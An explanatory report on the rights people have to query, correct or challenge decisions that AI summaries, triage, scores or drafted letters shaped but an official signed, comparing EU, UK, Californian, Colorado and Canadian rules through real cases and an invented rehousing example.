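# How people can query, correct or challenge decisions that AI influenced but a person made

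## How does AI shape a decision that a person makes?

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) when they decide who gets a visa, a benefit, a job interview or a flat. Often a person makes the decision after an AI system has supplied a summary, score, ranking, category, recommendation or draft. This report calls such decisions AI-influenced decisions. The affected person is the individual the decision concerns. The deciding organisation is the public body or company that makes the decision, and it is accountable for the result regardless of who built the software.

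Canada's federal government draws nearly the same boundary for its own rules. According to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even when an officer makes the final decision. Examples include systems that produce summaries or scores, or sort applications by complexity. The directive doesn't cover purely mechanical steps, such as sorting applicants by province under a fixed legal rule, because they don't replace anyone's judgment. Coverage doesn't depend on technical sophistication, so the directive can apply to a crude scoring rule but not to a spam filter.

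AI can shape the information the official reads, the order in which cases come up, the category a case receives, and the explanation sent out at the end. The typical error differs at each of these points, as does the reason the official may miss it.

### The information an official sees

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a large language model (software that generates text) to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which officials with the tool spent 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing transcripts. Specialists checked every summary before officials used it and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. With only the screened summaries in use, the evaluation found no effect on the quality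 of decisions, and none of the 11 officials interviewed felt that a summary had influenced them.

Summaries in live use are not screened in this way. The Home Office extended the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, draws on ministers' letters and freedom of information replies. It reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and found errors more often than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, gives the figure as 45 failures in 203 checked summaries, or 22%. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is hard to tell how serious those failures were.

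The typical error in a summary is an omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. It also reports a test of whether a second AI model could catch omissions, which measured how reliably the model scored a flawed note below an intact copy of the same note. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models tested reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, probably because an omission leaves no text to point at. Making the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

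People may be better than this at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But those physicians' job was to review notes. An official reads a summary to get through a long file faster, and can discover what is missing only by going back to the file. The Home Office's pilot summaries had no references to the transcript, so an official who went back to it had to search for the relevant passage.

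A summary can also mislead through its emphasis, without leaving out a fact or getting one wrong, so checking each sentence against the source may not reveal the problem. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a study of language models in policing, warns that this emphasis may change with the gender of the person described, as other researchers have shown for summaries of health care records.

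AI can also introduce invented facts into a decision. In February 2026 Canada's immigration department, IRCC, refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, on the ground that her job duties did not match her application. Powell (2026) recounts the case in a newspaper advice column. Those duties included "wiring and assembling control circuits", and the department's AI assistant had made them up, according to haroldbasset in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a Slashdot post that relays the Toronto Star's reporting. The refusal letter carried a disclaimer that an officer had verified all generated content. Adé could recognise that the duties were not hers, but an applicant whose summary leaves out a paragraph cannot detect the omission unless someone shows her the summary.

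### The order of cases

Triage means sorting cases by urgency, risk or type, which determines who handles them and when. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, uses a model to predict which of the messages that claimants send through their online accounts may indicate a risk of harm. Case managers can then answer those messages sooner. This is a real improvement for somebody in danger, as DWP notes that the manual flags the model replaced took over 24 hours.

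The most worrying error here is for the model to rank an urgent case as ordinary. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, the public record of a related tool, shows why nobody may notice. The software reads about 25,000 scanned letters a day and lists people who may be vulnerable. An analytics team checks the list and can remove false alarms, but a letter that the software wrongly passes over never reaches the list and goes on to ordinary sorting. The record has "N/A" under "appeals and review" because the output does not affect anyone's award. The amount of money does not change, but a person in crisis still loses time when their letter waits behind routine post.

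In Canada, software may influence visa decisions by sorting hundreds of thousands of applications a year before an officer opens the file. According to the *Question Period Note*, a ministerial briefing from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), none of these systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. The need for this training suggests that officers could otherwise read it that way. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed says that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, by IRCC's internal figures, and that a high-risk flag leads them to look for reasons to refuse.

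### The category of a case

Classification determines what kind of problem an official thinks they are dealing with. After the vulnerability check, the DWP software gives each remaining letter one of nine labels, such as "change of address" or "change of bank", and staff route the letter to the relevant benefit team. If a claimant reports a new address and a new bank account in one letter, the label seems bound to omit one of them.

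Staff may not notice that a case has been misclassified, because its category determines which questions they ask. A team that handles general enquiries checks whether it has answered the enquiry and has no reason to ask about medical need, so it may do its own job well and still miss the error. Sorting cases also takes judgement that can't safely be left to software. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through a family's case but could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the agency's goals for the family. The models did worse on more complex cases, where caseworkers would most like help.

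### The explanation

AI can also write part of the letter that explains a decision. The Independent describes Aigent, a DWP project meant to speed up disability benefit decisions by summarising evidence for inclusion in decision letters. In such a design, the official uses the generated summary to understand the evidence, and the claimant uses it to understand the reasons for the decision. If the summary leaves something out, the explanation given to the claimant leaves it out too.

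When AI drafts a letter explaining an official's decision, the error is usually a plausible reason that the official didn't actually have. The official tends to miss it because the letter reads well and gives the outcome he has already chosen. The affected person then uses her appeal to rebut a point that played no part in the decision.

Sometimes the organisation making a decision does not know that AI wrote the words. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the UK's borders inspector, found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office does not permit Copilot for either. Managers told inspectors that they had dealt with these instances. In the inspectorate's July 2025 survey, 38 of 252 decision makers had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decisions, though the figure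 does not show how many used them to draft letters. The Canadian guide excludes drafting documents from its scope, as an example of work that does not affect people's rights. That description fits a refusal letter badly, because the recipient has to answer the reasons it gives.

### A rehousing application

An invented case combines all four roles. A tenant applies to a public housing office for urgent rehousing and encloses a medical letter. An AI summary of the application omits the letter. Based on that summary, the system classifies the case as a general enquiry and scores it 42, below the urgent threshold of 60. An officer reads the summary, category and score, and refuses the application. AI drafts the refusal letter and the officer signs it. If the system had recorded the medical letter, it would have added 25 points, bringing the score to 67.

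The officer had three outputs that agreed with one another because they all left out the same thing. That kind of agreement is easy to mistake for corroboration, and he was not careless in any obvious way.

| Step | What went wrong | Where a challenge could bite |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | It omits the medical letter | Ask to see the summary and have the letter recorded |
| Category | General enquiry instead of urgent rehousing | Contest the category, so that the right team takes the case |
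| Score | 42 instead of 67 | Ask which facts earned points and demand a recalculation |
| Refusal | The officer relied on the outputs | Ask for a fresh look by someone who reads the medical letter itself |
| Refusal letter | Its reasons rest on the incomplete summary | Show that they ignore evidence the tenant supplied |

### Query, correction and challenge

The tenant can query, correct or challenge the decision, and people often confuse the three. In a query, she asks what happened and why. She needs to know little more than that a decision exists and whom to ask. If the query succeeds, she learns that AI took part, what it produced and what the officer did with it, but the refusal still stands.

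A correction fixes wrong information in a record. To get one, the applicant must know what the record contains and be able to prove the error, which here means seeing the summary and producing the letter. Correcting the record may not get her a flat, because the officer refused her based on the old record and someone still has to decide again.

A challenge asks for a different outcome, and its remedy is a new decision. To make one, the applicant needs the criteria (60 points means urgent), the reasons for the refusal and any evidence against them. If she doesn't correct the record first, a second officer may read the same summary and refuse again in good faith.

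The tenant in the rehousing case needs more than information to get from her query to a new decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that technical explanations of a model's output cannot satisfy a right to contest, and that people must also be able to add information in support of their case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) takes a similar view of counterfactual explanations, which state what change in a person's data would have changed the result. It argues that they serve contestation better with procedural support around them. If the tenant is told "With a medical letter on file you would have scored 67", she learns that the letter is missing. A statement that a larger household would have lifted her score over 60 might be just as accurate, but it would not tell her about the letter.

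People can make these three requests through several legal routes. Data protection rights let them see the personal data an organisation holds about them and have inaccuracies corrected. In the EU and the UK, people have further rights over decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which may or may not include the decision in the tenant's case. In an internal complaint, a person asks the organisation that made the decision to examine its own conduct, which may lead to an apology, a repair or a reconsideration. In an appeal on the merits, a separate body such as a tribunal decides whether the outcome was right and can usually replace it. Judicial review is narrower because the court considers whether the decision was lawful, for instance whether the officer followed a fair procedure and considered the relevant evidence. The court normally sends an unlawful decision back for someone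 to make again.

A trade secret can block any of these. It is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque because they are too complex to follow from those that are opaque because their owners withhold the details. The 25 points for a medical letter would be opaque in the second way, since anyone could understand them once told.

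### Whether a signature is enough

Governments that use these tools tend to hold that ordinary remedies are enough because a person makes the decision. In *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, the Home Office minister Norris (2026) said that officials cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. IRCC told New Canadian Media that refused applicants receive written reasons and can request reconsideration. The argument for this position is a good one, because an appeal tests the outcome and the origin of a mistake need not matter. A tribunal that reads the tenant's medical letter can correct the decision without knowing that a summary existed. Similarly, Cassandra Fultz, who represents immigration applicants, told New Canadian Media that Canadian law already requires reasons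 that respond to the evidence, and that boilerplate fails that standard whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Others think people need specific rights when AI influences a decision. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion for the campaign group Open Rights Group. According to EIN, an immigration law site, it stresses that the asylum tools create new text for the official to consider instead of merely indexing the sources. Illingworth observes that asylum claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary of it. On this view, people cannot use an ordinary appeal well if they do not know what the official read. The lawyer Yameena Ansari adds that Canadian applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification.

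Rights of this kind need a rule for when they apply, and nobody has found a clear one. *The right to human decision*, which compares proposals including those of the African Union and Uruguay, notes that the line between a human and an AI decision is often unclear and that hybrid decision-making will blur it further. The opposing view also has a weakness, since it assumes that officials read past the summary. The 32% time saving in the Home Office pilot doesn't show whether they do, because officials may have skimmed or may simply have needed less time to remind themselves of an interview.

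The ordinary appeal would probably work for the tenant, provided that one exists and she encloses the letter again. But if the score of 42 had only moved her application to the back of the queue, no officer would have refused it, and she would have no decision to appeal.

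## When does the law treat a human decision as an automated one?

A person's rights against an AI-influenced decision depend on whether the law counts it as human or automated. The strongest rights in EU and UK data protection law apply only to solely automated decisions, which have no meaningful human involvement. If the housing tenant's refusal counts as solely automated, she can ask for a person to step in, put her side of the case and contest the outcome, and the office must explain the logic behind her score of 42. If the officer's signature makes it a human decision, she loses those rights but can still see and correct her personal data and use any appeal that housing law gives her.

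Laws differ on when a human decision counts as automated. Under EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules, it depends mainly on what the official did, while under Colorado's new law and the EU's AI Act, it depends on what the software contributed. If an official reads an applicant's whole file, thinks hard about it and also gives some weight to a score, California treats the decision as human, but in Colorado the applicant may have a right to learn what the score contributed.

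### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers only decisions that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as the refusal of a loan or a job can. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

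EU data protection regulators said in guidelines they finalised in 2018 that a decision can still be "solely" automated when a person is involved. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count. Without this requirement, an organisation could avoid the rules by paying someone to press a button. The requirement doesn't settle whether a decision is solely automated when an official has real authority to change it but hardly ever uses that authority.

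The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a version of that case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

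The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA had argued that only the bank made a decision. If the Court had agreed, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation, and the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, couldn't have given one. The ruling placed the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA, which knew how it was calculated.

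The Court did not say how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. The case was an easy one, because the German court that referred it had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. A lender that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview could reasonably claim that it does not draw on the score strongly enough. The German court considered evidence of what usually happened after a low score, and did not have to establish what an individual bank clerk was thinking.

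The judgment only partly fits the tenant's case. SCHUFA sold its score to a separate bank, whereas the housing office both ran the scoring and made the decision, so the office can't say that somebody else holds the explanation. Her better argument under Article 22 is that officers follow the score so regularly that their sign-off has no real effect on the decision. The judgment supports this argument because the Court treated a pattern of reliance as relevant.

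The European Commission has proposed a new text for Article 22 of the GDPR in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published on 19 November 2025. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not move the line between human and automated decisions. It would make automated decisions easier to justify, because an organisation could rely on a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the AI amendments as one part of the package. Those amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and rules on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR. The change to Article 22 was still a proposal at that date.

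### Article 22A in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make such decisions more freely than under the EU text, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider it but need not follow it.

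*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It sets out how the ICO interprets the new test. The ICO published it for consultation, so the final criteria may differ.

On ICO's reading, software makes a decision only if it evaluates something about the person. A lettings platform does this when it judges would-be tenants by their rental history and payment behaviour, whereas a payment system that rejects certain types of card only applies a rule that a human has already set. The housing office's software had to work out from the tenant's papers what she was asking for and what evidence she had sent, and it made its mistake at that step. This weakens any claim by the office that its score resembles the payment system because 25 points for a medical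 letter is a fixed rule. ICO lists the refusal of housing support among decisions with a legal effect, so the effect on her is not in doubt.

Under the ICO's draft, human involvement is meaningful if someone with the authority and discretion to change the decision reviews it while the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer must also be trained in the system's logic, limitations and risks, and must take the relevant data and factors into account. These criteria apply to every decision the organisation makes about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does only typing in the data. The ICO also wants organisations to record what the human did.

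The timing of human involvement also matters. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits, and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. The ICO treats the original decision as automated. The customer may be entitled to a later human review, but that review can't make the original decision a human one.

A warning for lateness passes the test if a clocking-in system flags an employee and a manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue the warning. The manager can see the information that matters, but the housing officer could not. The officer may have had the power to depart from the score, and he looked at the summary, the category and the score. Under the draft, he should consider the relevant data "on which the decision was based", and the office could reply that the decision was based on those three outputs, all of which he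 read. The draft's wording doesn't quite rule out that reply, but accepting it would make the test far too easy to pass, because an official would have no duty to read any document the system hid from him.

A scoring system that awards points for medical letters uses health data. If the refusal was solely automated, the office is therefore also subject to UK restrictions on solely automated decisions based even partly on health data or other sensitive categories of data. It needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, it also needs a contract or legal authority.

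### What hiring managers do with low scores

ICO has also reviewed how more than 30 employers use automated recruitment tools. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting March 2026 report, compares the employers' accounts of their hiring processes with evidence of how managers used the scores. ICO also held a roundtable with stakeholders and drew on separate research into public attitudes. The chapter refers to "most employers" and to things ICO "frequently" saw, but does not estimate how many candidates' applications went unread.

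Most of the employers thought that their tools only supported decisions. The software analysed written applications and skills tests and gave each candidate a suitability score. A hiring manager then looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose who went through. The ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications prioritised the highest scorers and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of the rest. For some low scorers the manager rubber-stamped the result, and for others nobody intervened.

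In one case study, the tool rates every candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open each candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she starts with the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager issues them. It contrasts her with a recruiter who could be using identical software but goes through all the scores and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides about each person.

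Nobody can classify a decision just by inspecting the software or reading the written procedure, because two people who apply for the same job through the same tool can get different kinds of decision. The candidate who gets through has probably had a human decision and has no reason to complain, while the candidate with the low score has had an automated one and may well have a reason.

The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The figure comes from a vendor, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, rejections that a person rubber-stamped would be in addition to these fully automated ones.

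The ICO lets employers either involve a person properly in the decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. Its view of the red candidates is a regulator's interpretation. Article 22A does not spell out what makes human involvement meaningful, so a court might be more willing than the ICO to count a glance as meaningful.

### California and Colorado

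California's privacy rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide "without human involvement", so the word "substantially" adds little. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to change the result. The rules cover significant decisions in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use such technology for these decisions must give people notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out.

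Commercial advisers present the definition as a way to stay outside the rules. National Law Review calls it the "human involvement" exception and says organisations can use it to avoid burdensome compliance work. But California's test is stricter than the UK draft about what a reviewer must consider, the point that matters most to the tenant. Her medical letter was plainly relevant to the decision, so a reviewer who never opened it has not met the condition, regardless of what he read in the summary.

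The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which responds to public comments on the rules the agency wrote, qualifies this slightly. A reviewer need not analyse "all" information, so an officer might argue that he had no way of knowing about the letter. The tenant could reply that she enclosed it with her application. The rules also exempt some ordinary tools, such as calculators, but to prevent evasion the exemption lapses if a business lets one of them replace human decision-making. California's rules bind only businesses, so they would not help the tenant against a public housing office, but they could help her against a large private landlord that used the same software.

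The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Its duties apply when an organisation uses technology to "materially influence" a decision about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output does this if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or classifying people. Incidental and clerical uses don't count. The definition doesn't depend on human involvement, so a company can't avoid the Act by adding a careful human reviewer. After an adverse outcome, the person is entitled to a plain description of the technology's role and can ask for correction and human review.

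Because this test is so broad, its exclusions matter, and several of them concern summaries and drafts. The Act excludes any tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. It separately excludes AI used to summarise or present information if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the result. It also excludes administrative routing, customer service triage and the communication of decisions as routine matters, unless they materially influence whether someone gets the service.

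The exclusion should not apply to the tenant's case because of the word "solely". The tool did more than prepare papers for a human, since its summary informed the officer but also fed the category and the score. If there had been no category or score, and the officer had refused her on the strength of the summary alone, the missing letter would have done the same damage, but the Act would probably give her nothing. The Home Office's asylum summaries would fit this exclusion well if Colorado law applied to them. The legislature seems to have assumed that summaries are harmless, but the audits of AI-drafted clinical notes found that omissions were the most common error. The Act also excludes a tool that only drafts refusal letters, even if it supplies reasons that the officer never had.

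The Act does not count fraud prevention, including identity checks, as a consequential decision. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms automatically count as complying with the Act in their insurance business. Most of the Act does not apply to health care providers and health plans covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. They must still make some disclosures to patients, for example about AI used to decide who gets financial assistance.

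It is unclear whether a public housing office has duties under the Act. The Act's list of subjects includes essential government services, but the duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado". The provisions for schools mention district complaint and appeal processes, which suggests the legislature had at least some public bodies in mind. The attorney general, who enforces these duties, may issue rules with presumptions and examples of material influence.

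### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The current wording, in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, does not include the word "solely". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

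Article 86 does not settle how far a decision must be based on the AI system's output. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European Consumer Organisation, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. That reading is narrower than the article's wording, which is surprising for a consumer group, and deployers may well quote it. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. A person subject to a solely automated decision must therefore look to the GDPR, under which the Court recognised such a right in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

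Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, asylum claims and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The last should cover a rehousing application. But under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. The exemption is for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or carry out a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives file indexing, text processing and document translation as examples of preparatory tasks, so a provider could plausibly claim that a summarising tool is preparatory too.

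The exemption never applies to a system on the list that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation. The tenant's score is profiling because it uses facts about her to rate how urgently she needs a home. A separate summarising tool is harder to classify. Shortening the text does not evaluate anyone, but a summary that describes her need as routine comes close to doing so.

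Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies for the exemption. The European Union's 2026 amendments simplified the registration of exempt systems, but a provider must still document its assessment before putting the system on the market. National authorities can ask to see the documentation, though Article 6 does not give the affected person a right to see it.

The amendments also gave these two articles different start dates. They postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, including Article 6(3), to 2 December 2027. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows the same postponement. Legislators did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on a literal reading that article has applied since 2 August 2026, which remains the Act's general start date.

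A deployer has two good replies to anyone who invokes the Article 86 right to an explanation now. First, the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the provision that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply yet. Second, Article 111(2) gives older systems a grace period. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act applies to its operators only after a significant change to its design. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86, so a private employer could keep using an unaltered 2026 hiring tool for years without owing anyone an explanation under that article. The preamble to the amendments extends the grace period to later copies of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

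The tenant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which anyone can already read, and that legislators would have said so explicitly if they had wanted to postpone the right. The argument is reasonable, but she would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027. If the housing office uses an older system, she may have to wait until August 2030.

### The rehousing case under each test

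This section considers the same housing office in each jurisdiction, using two versions of the case. In the actual case, the officer read only the summary, category and score. In the variant, he also reads the medical letter and the rest of the file, gives the score some weight, and still refuses.

| Test | What decides it | The case as it happened | The variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether a person really took part in the decision | Probably automated, if the officer simply adopted the outputs | Human |
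| SCHUFA | Whether the decision-maker draws strongly on a score | Arguable, if officers nearly always follow the score, but the Court dealt with a score from a separate company | Probably human |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Probably automated on ICO's draft criteria | Human, if he had the training and authority |
| California | Whether a reviewer analysed the output and other relevant information | Automated if a private landlord did it, but the rules don't bind a public office | Human |
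| Colorado, from 2027 | Whether the output affected the outcome as more than a minimal factor | Within the Act, if a public office counts as a deployer | Within the Act if the score affected the outcome |
| AI Act Article 86 | Whether the decision rested on the output of a high-risk system | Within the article, but perhaps not enforceable until 2027 or 2030 | Arguable, with the same doubt about dates |

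The answers in the third column are often conditional because the story of the refusal leaves out facts that the tests depend on. We don't know whether the officer was trained in how the score worked, whether his managers would have accepted a departure from it, or how often his colleagues departed from the scores they were given. A real tenant would know even less, since she would have only the refusal letter he signed.

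### The argument over narrow thresholds

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed rules covering technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, then narrowed them to technology that substantially replaces those decisions. Businesses complained about cost and said a broad definition would cover decades-old tools such as hiring platforms, inventory systems and software that works out who has earned a routine bonus. Supporters of the narrower wording said it would give companies and consumers more certainty about which technologies the rules covered. Some businesses wanted the rules to cover only fully automated systems, but the agency refused because the statute does not say "solely".

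There are good reasons for the law to treat few human decisions as automated. Almost every office decision passes through software that sorts or filters something, and if each one came with a notice, people would soon stop reading the notices. A narrow threshold also gives organisations a reason to involve a human properly, since doing so takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

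The argument that a narrow test is clearer is weaker. By ICO's account, most of the employers it examined got the answer wrong when applying one. They said a manager had made the selection, but ICO said the manager had probably not read some candidates' answers. Even a test with a short definition is unclear if its result depends on how attentively someone looked at a screen.

Opponents of the narrower wording told the Californian agency that companies could exempt influential systems by adding minimal human involvement. They said businesses had already done this to get around New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. They also cited research showing that people rely too much on automated systems, and some asked for a rule that reviewers must have enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency answered that a business cannot escape the rules by certifying itself,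 and that a duty to analyse the output already includes spending the necessary time on it. That is a fair reading of the text, but the duty helps only if somebody checks how reviews are done, because a manager who spends a few seconds on each low scorer would break the rule while the company's records still showed a human decision.

The affected person is badly placed to check how the decision was made. To claim rights over an automated decision, the tenant has to show that the officer merely adopted the score. She would need to know what he read, how long he spent on it and how often officers depart from the scores, but the office holds all of this information. A right to an explanation is of little use to her if she needs most of that explanation to prove she is entitled to it.

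A broader threshold, like the one in Canada's federal directive, eases the problem because the office can state that it used a score without anyone examining the officer's conduct. But legislators then have to decide which minor uses to leave out, and they can easily exclude something that matters, as Colorado's treatment of summaries shows.

Legislators could also keep a narrow threshold but make the organisation justify its position. In its draft, the ICO already asks for a record of how the human took part in each decision. BEUC wants deployers who believe they owe no explanation under Article 86 to tell the person why within a short, fixed period. A similar duty would require the housing office to list what its officer had read before he refused the tenant, and that list would not include her medical letter.

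## How can a person find out that AI was used and what it contributed?

The rehousing tenant's refusal letter has an officer's name on it. If the letter doesn't mention an AI summary or score, she will assume that the officer read her papers and was not persuaded, so she will appeal by arguing that her illness is serious. But the actual mistake was that the officer never saw her medical letter, and her appeal won't address that. She can't challenge the AI's influence if she doesn't know about it, and the office has little reason to tell her.

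### Notices before the decision

The tenant could first learn that AI is involved from a notice when she applies. EU and UK data protection laws require organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions. If officials make the decisions, the organisation can usually describe its use of personal data in general terms without naming any software. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring a deployer to tell people when a high-risk system on the Annex III list makes decisions about them or assists in making them. The tenant's case would count as assisting, but this duty, like the Article 86 right to an explanation, depends on the postponed high-risk rules.

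Colorado's new law also covers software that only assists. The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed requires an organisation to give clear and conspicuous notice before it uses such software to materially influence a decision, with instructions for finding out more. A prominent link near the application form is enough. Every applicant sees the same notice, so it can't include how the software assessed a particular case, and applicants read it before the decision, when they have the least reason to care.

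California requires a fuller notice, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the two states' rules published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A Californian business must explain which categories of personal information affect the output, how it will use the output, what part a human plays and what happens to people who opt out. People can later ask for the output itself. The rules apply only where software substantially replaces human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Slightly perversely, Californians therefore get the best information about systems that no human properly supervises, and may get none about a score that a manager carefully weighs against other evidence.

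### The decision letter

People can sometimes learn from the decision letter that AI was used. The disclaimer in Kémy Adé's refusal letter from the Canadian immigration department at least showed that AI had generated some of the content.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require an organisation to write to the person within 30 days of an adverse outcome, meaning a refusal or materially worse terms. The organisation must describe the decision and the software's role in it in plain language, and explain the person's rights to correction and human review. It must also offer a simple way to learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. If the organisation withholds a trade secret, it must tell the person that it has done so.

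The first draft of the state attorney general's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required organisations to give the principal reasons for the outcome and, if one of those reasons was a score, the score itself. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the October draft dropped the separate duty to give principal reasons, though the phrase survived in several examples. The duty to disclose a score depended on the principal reasons, so it may have been dropped too.

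The October draft still required organisations to give a specific and accurate account of the software's role, including any human reviewers, and to answer requests for more detail within 15 days. They also had to state whether the software had worked from insufficient or incomplete information. That statement might have given the tenant the clue she needs, but an organisation can only report a gap it has noticed, and software that skipped an enclosed letter would probably treat the file as complete.

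Some of the sample wording in the August draft gives little detail. A student who receives half the scholarship she hoped for would learn that the school used an automated system and that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision", but not whether the reviewer read her bank statements or only the system's conclusion about them.

The department adopted the rules on 19 November, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a law firm's note on the adopted version, explains that an output may count as a material influence if the decision-maker reviews it or if it filters the information they see. According to Mondaq, the October draft presumed material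 influence if an official saw a score and the decision matched it, unless the organisation showed that the score was only a minimal factor. Such a presumption means that the affected person does not have to prove what the official was thinking.

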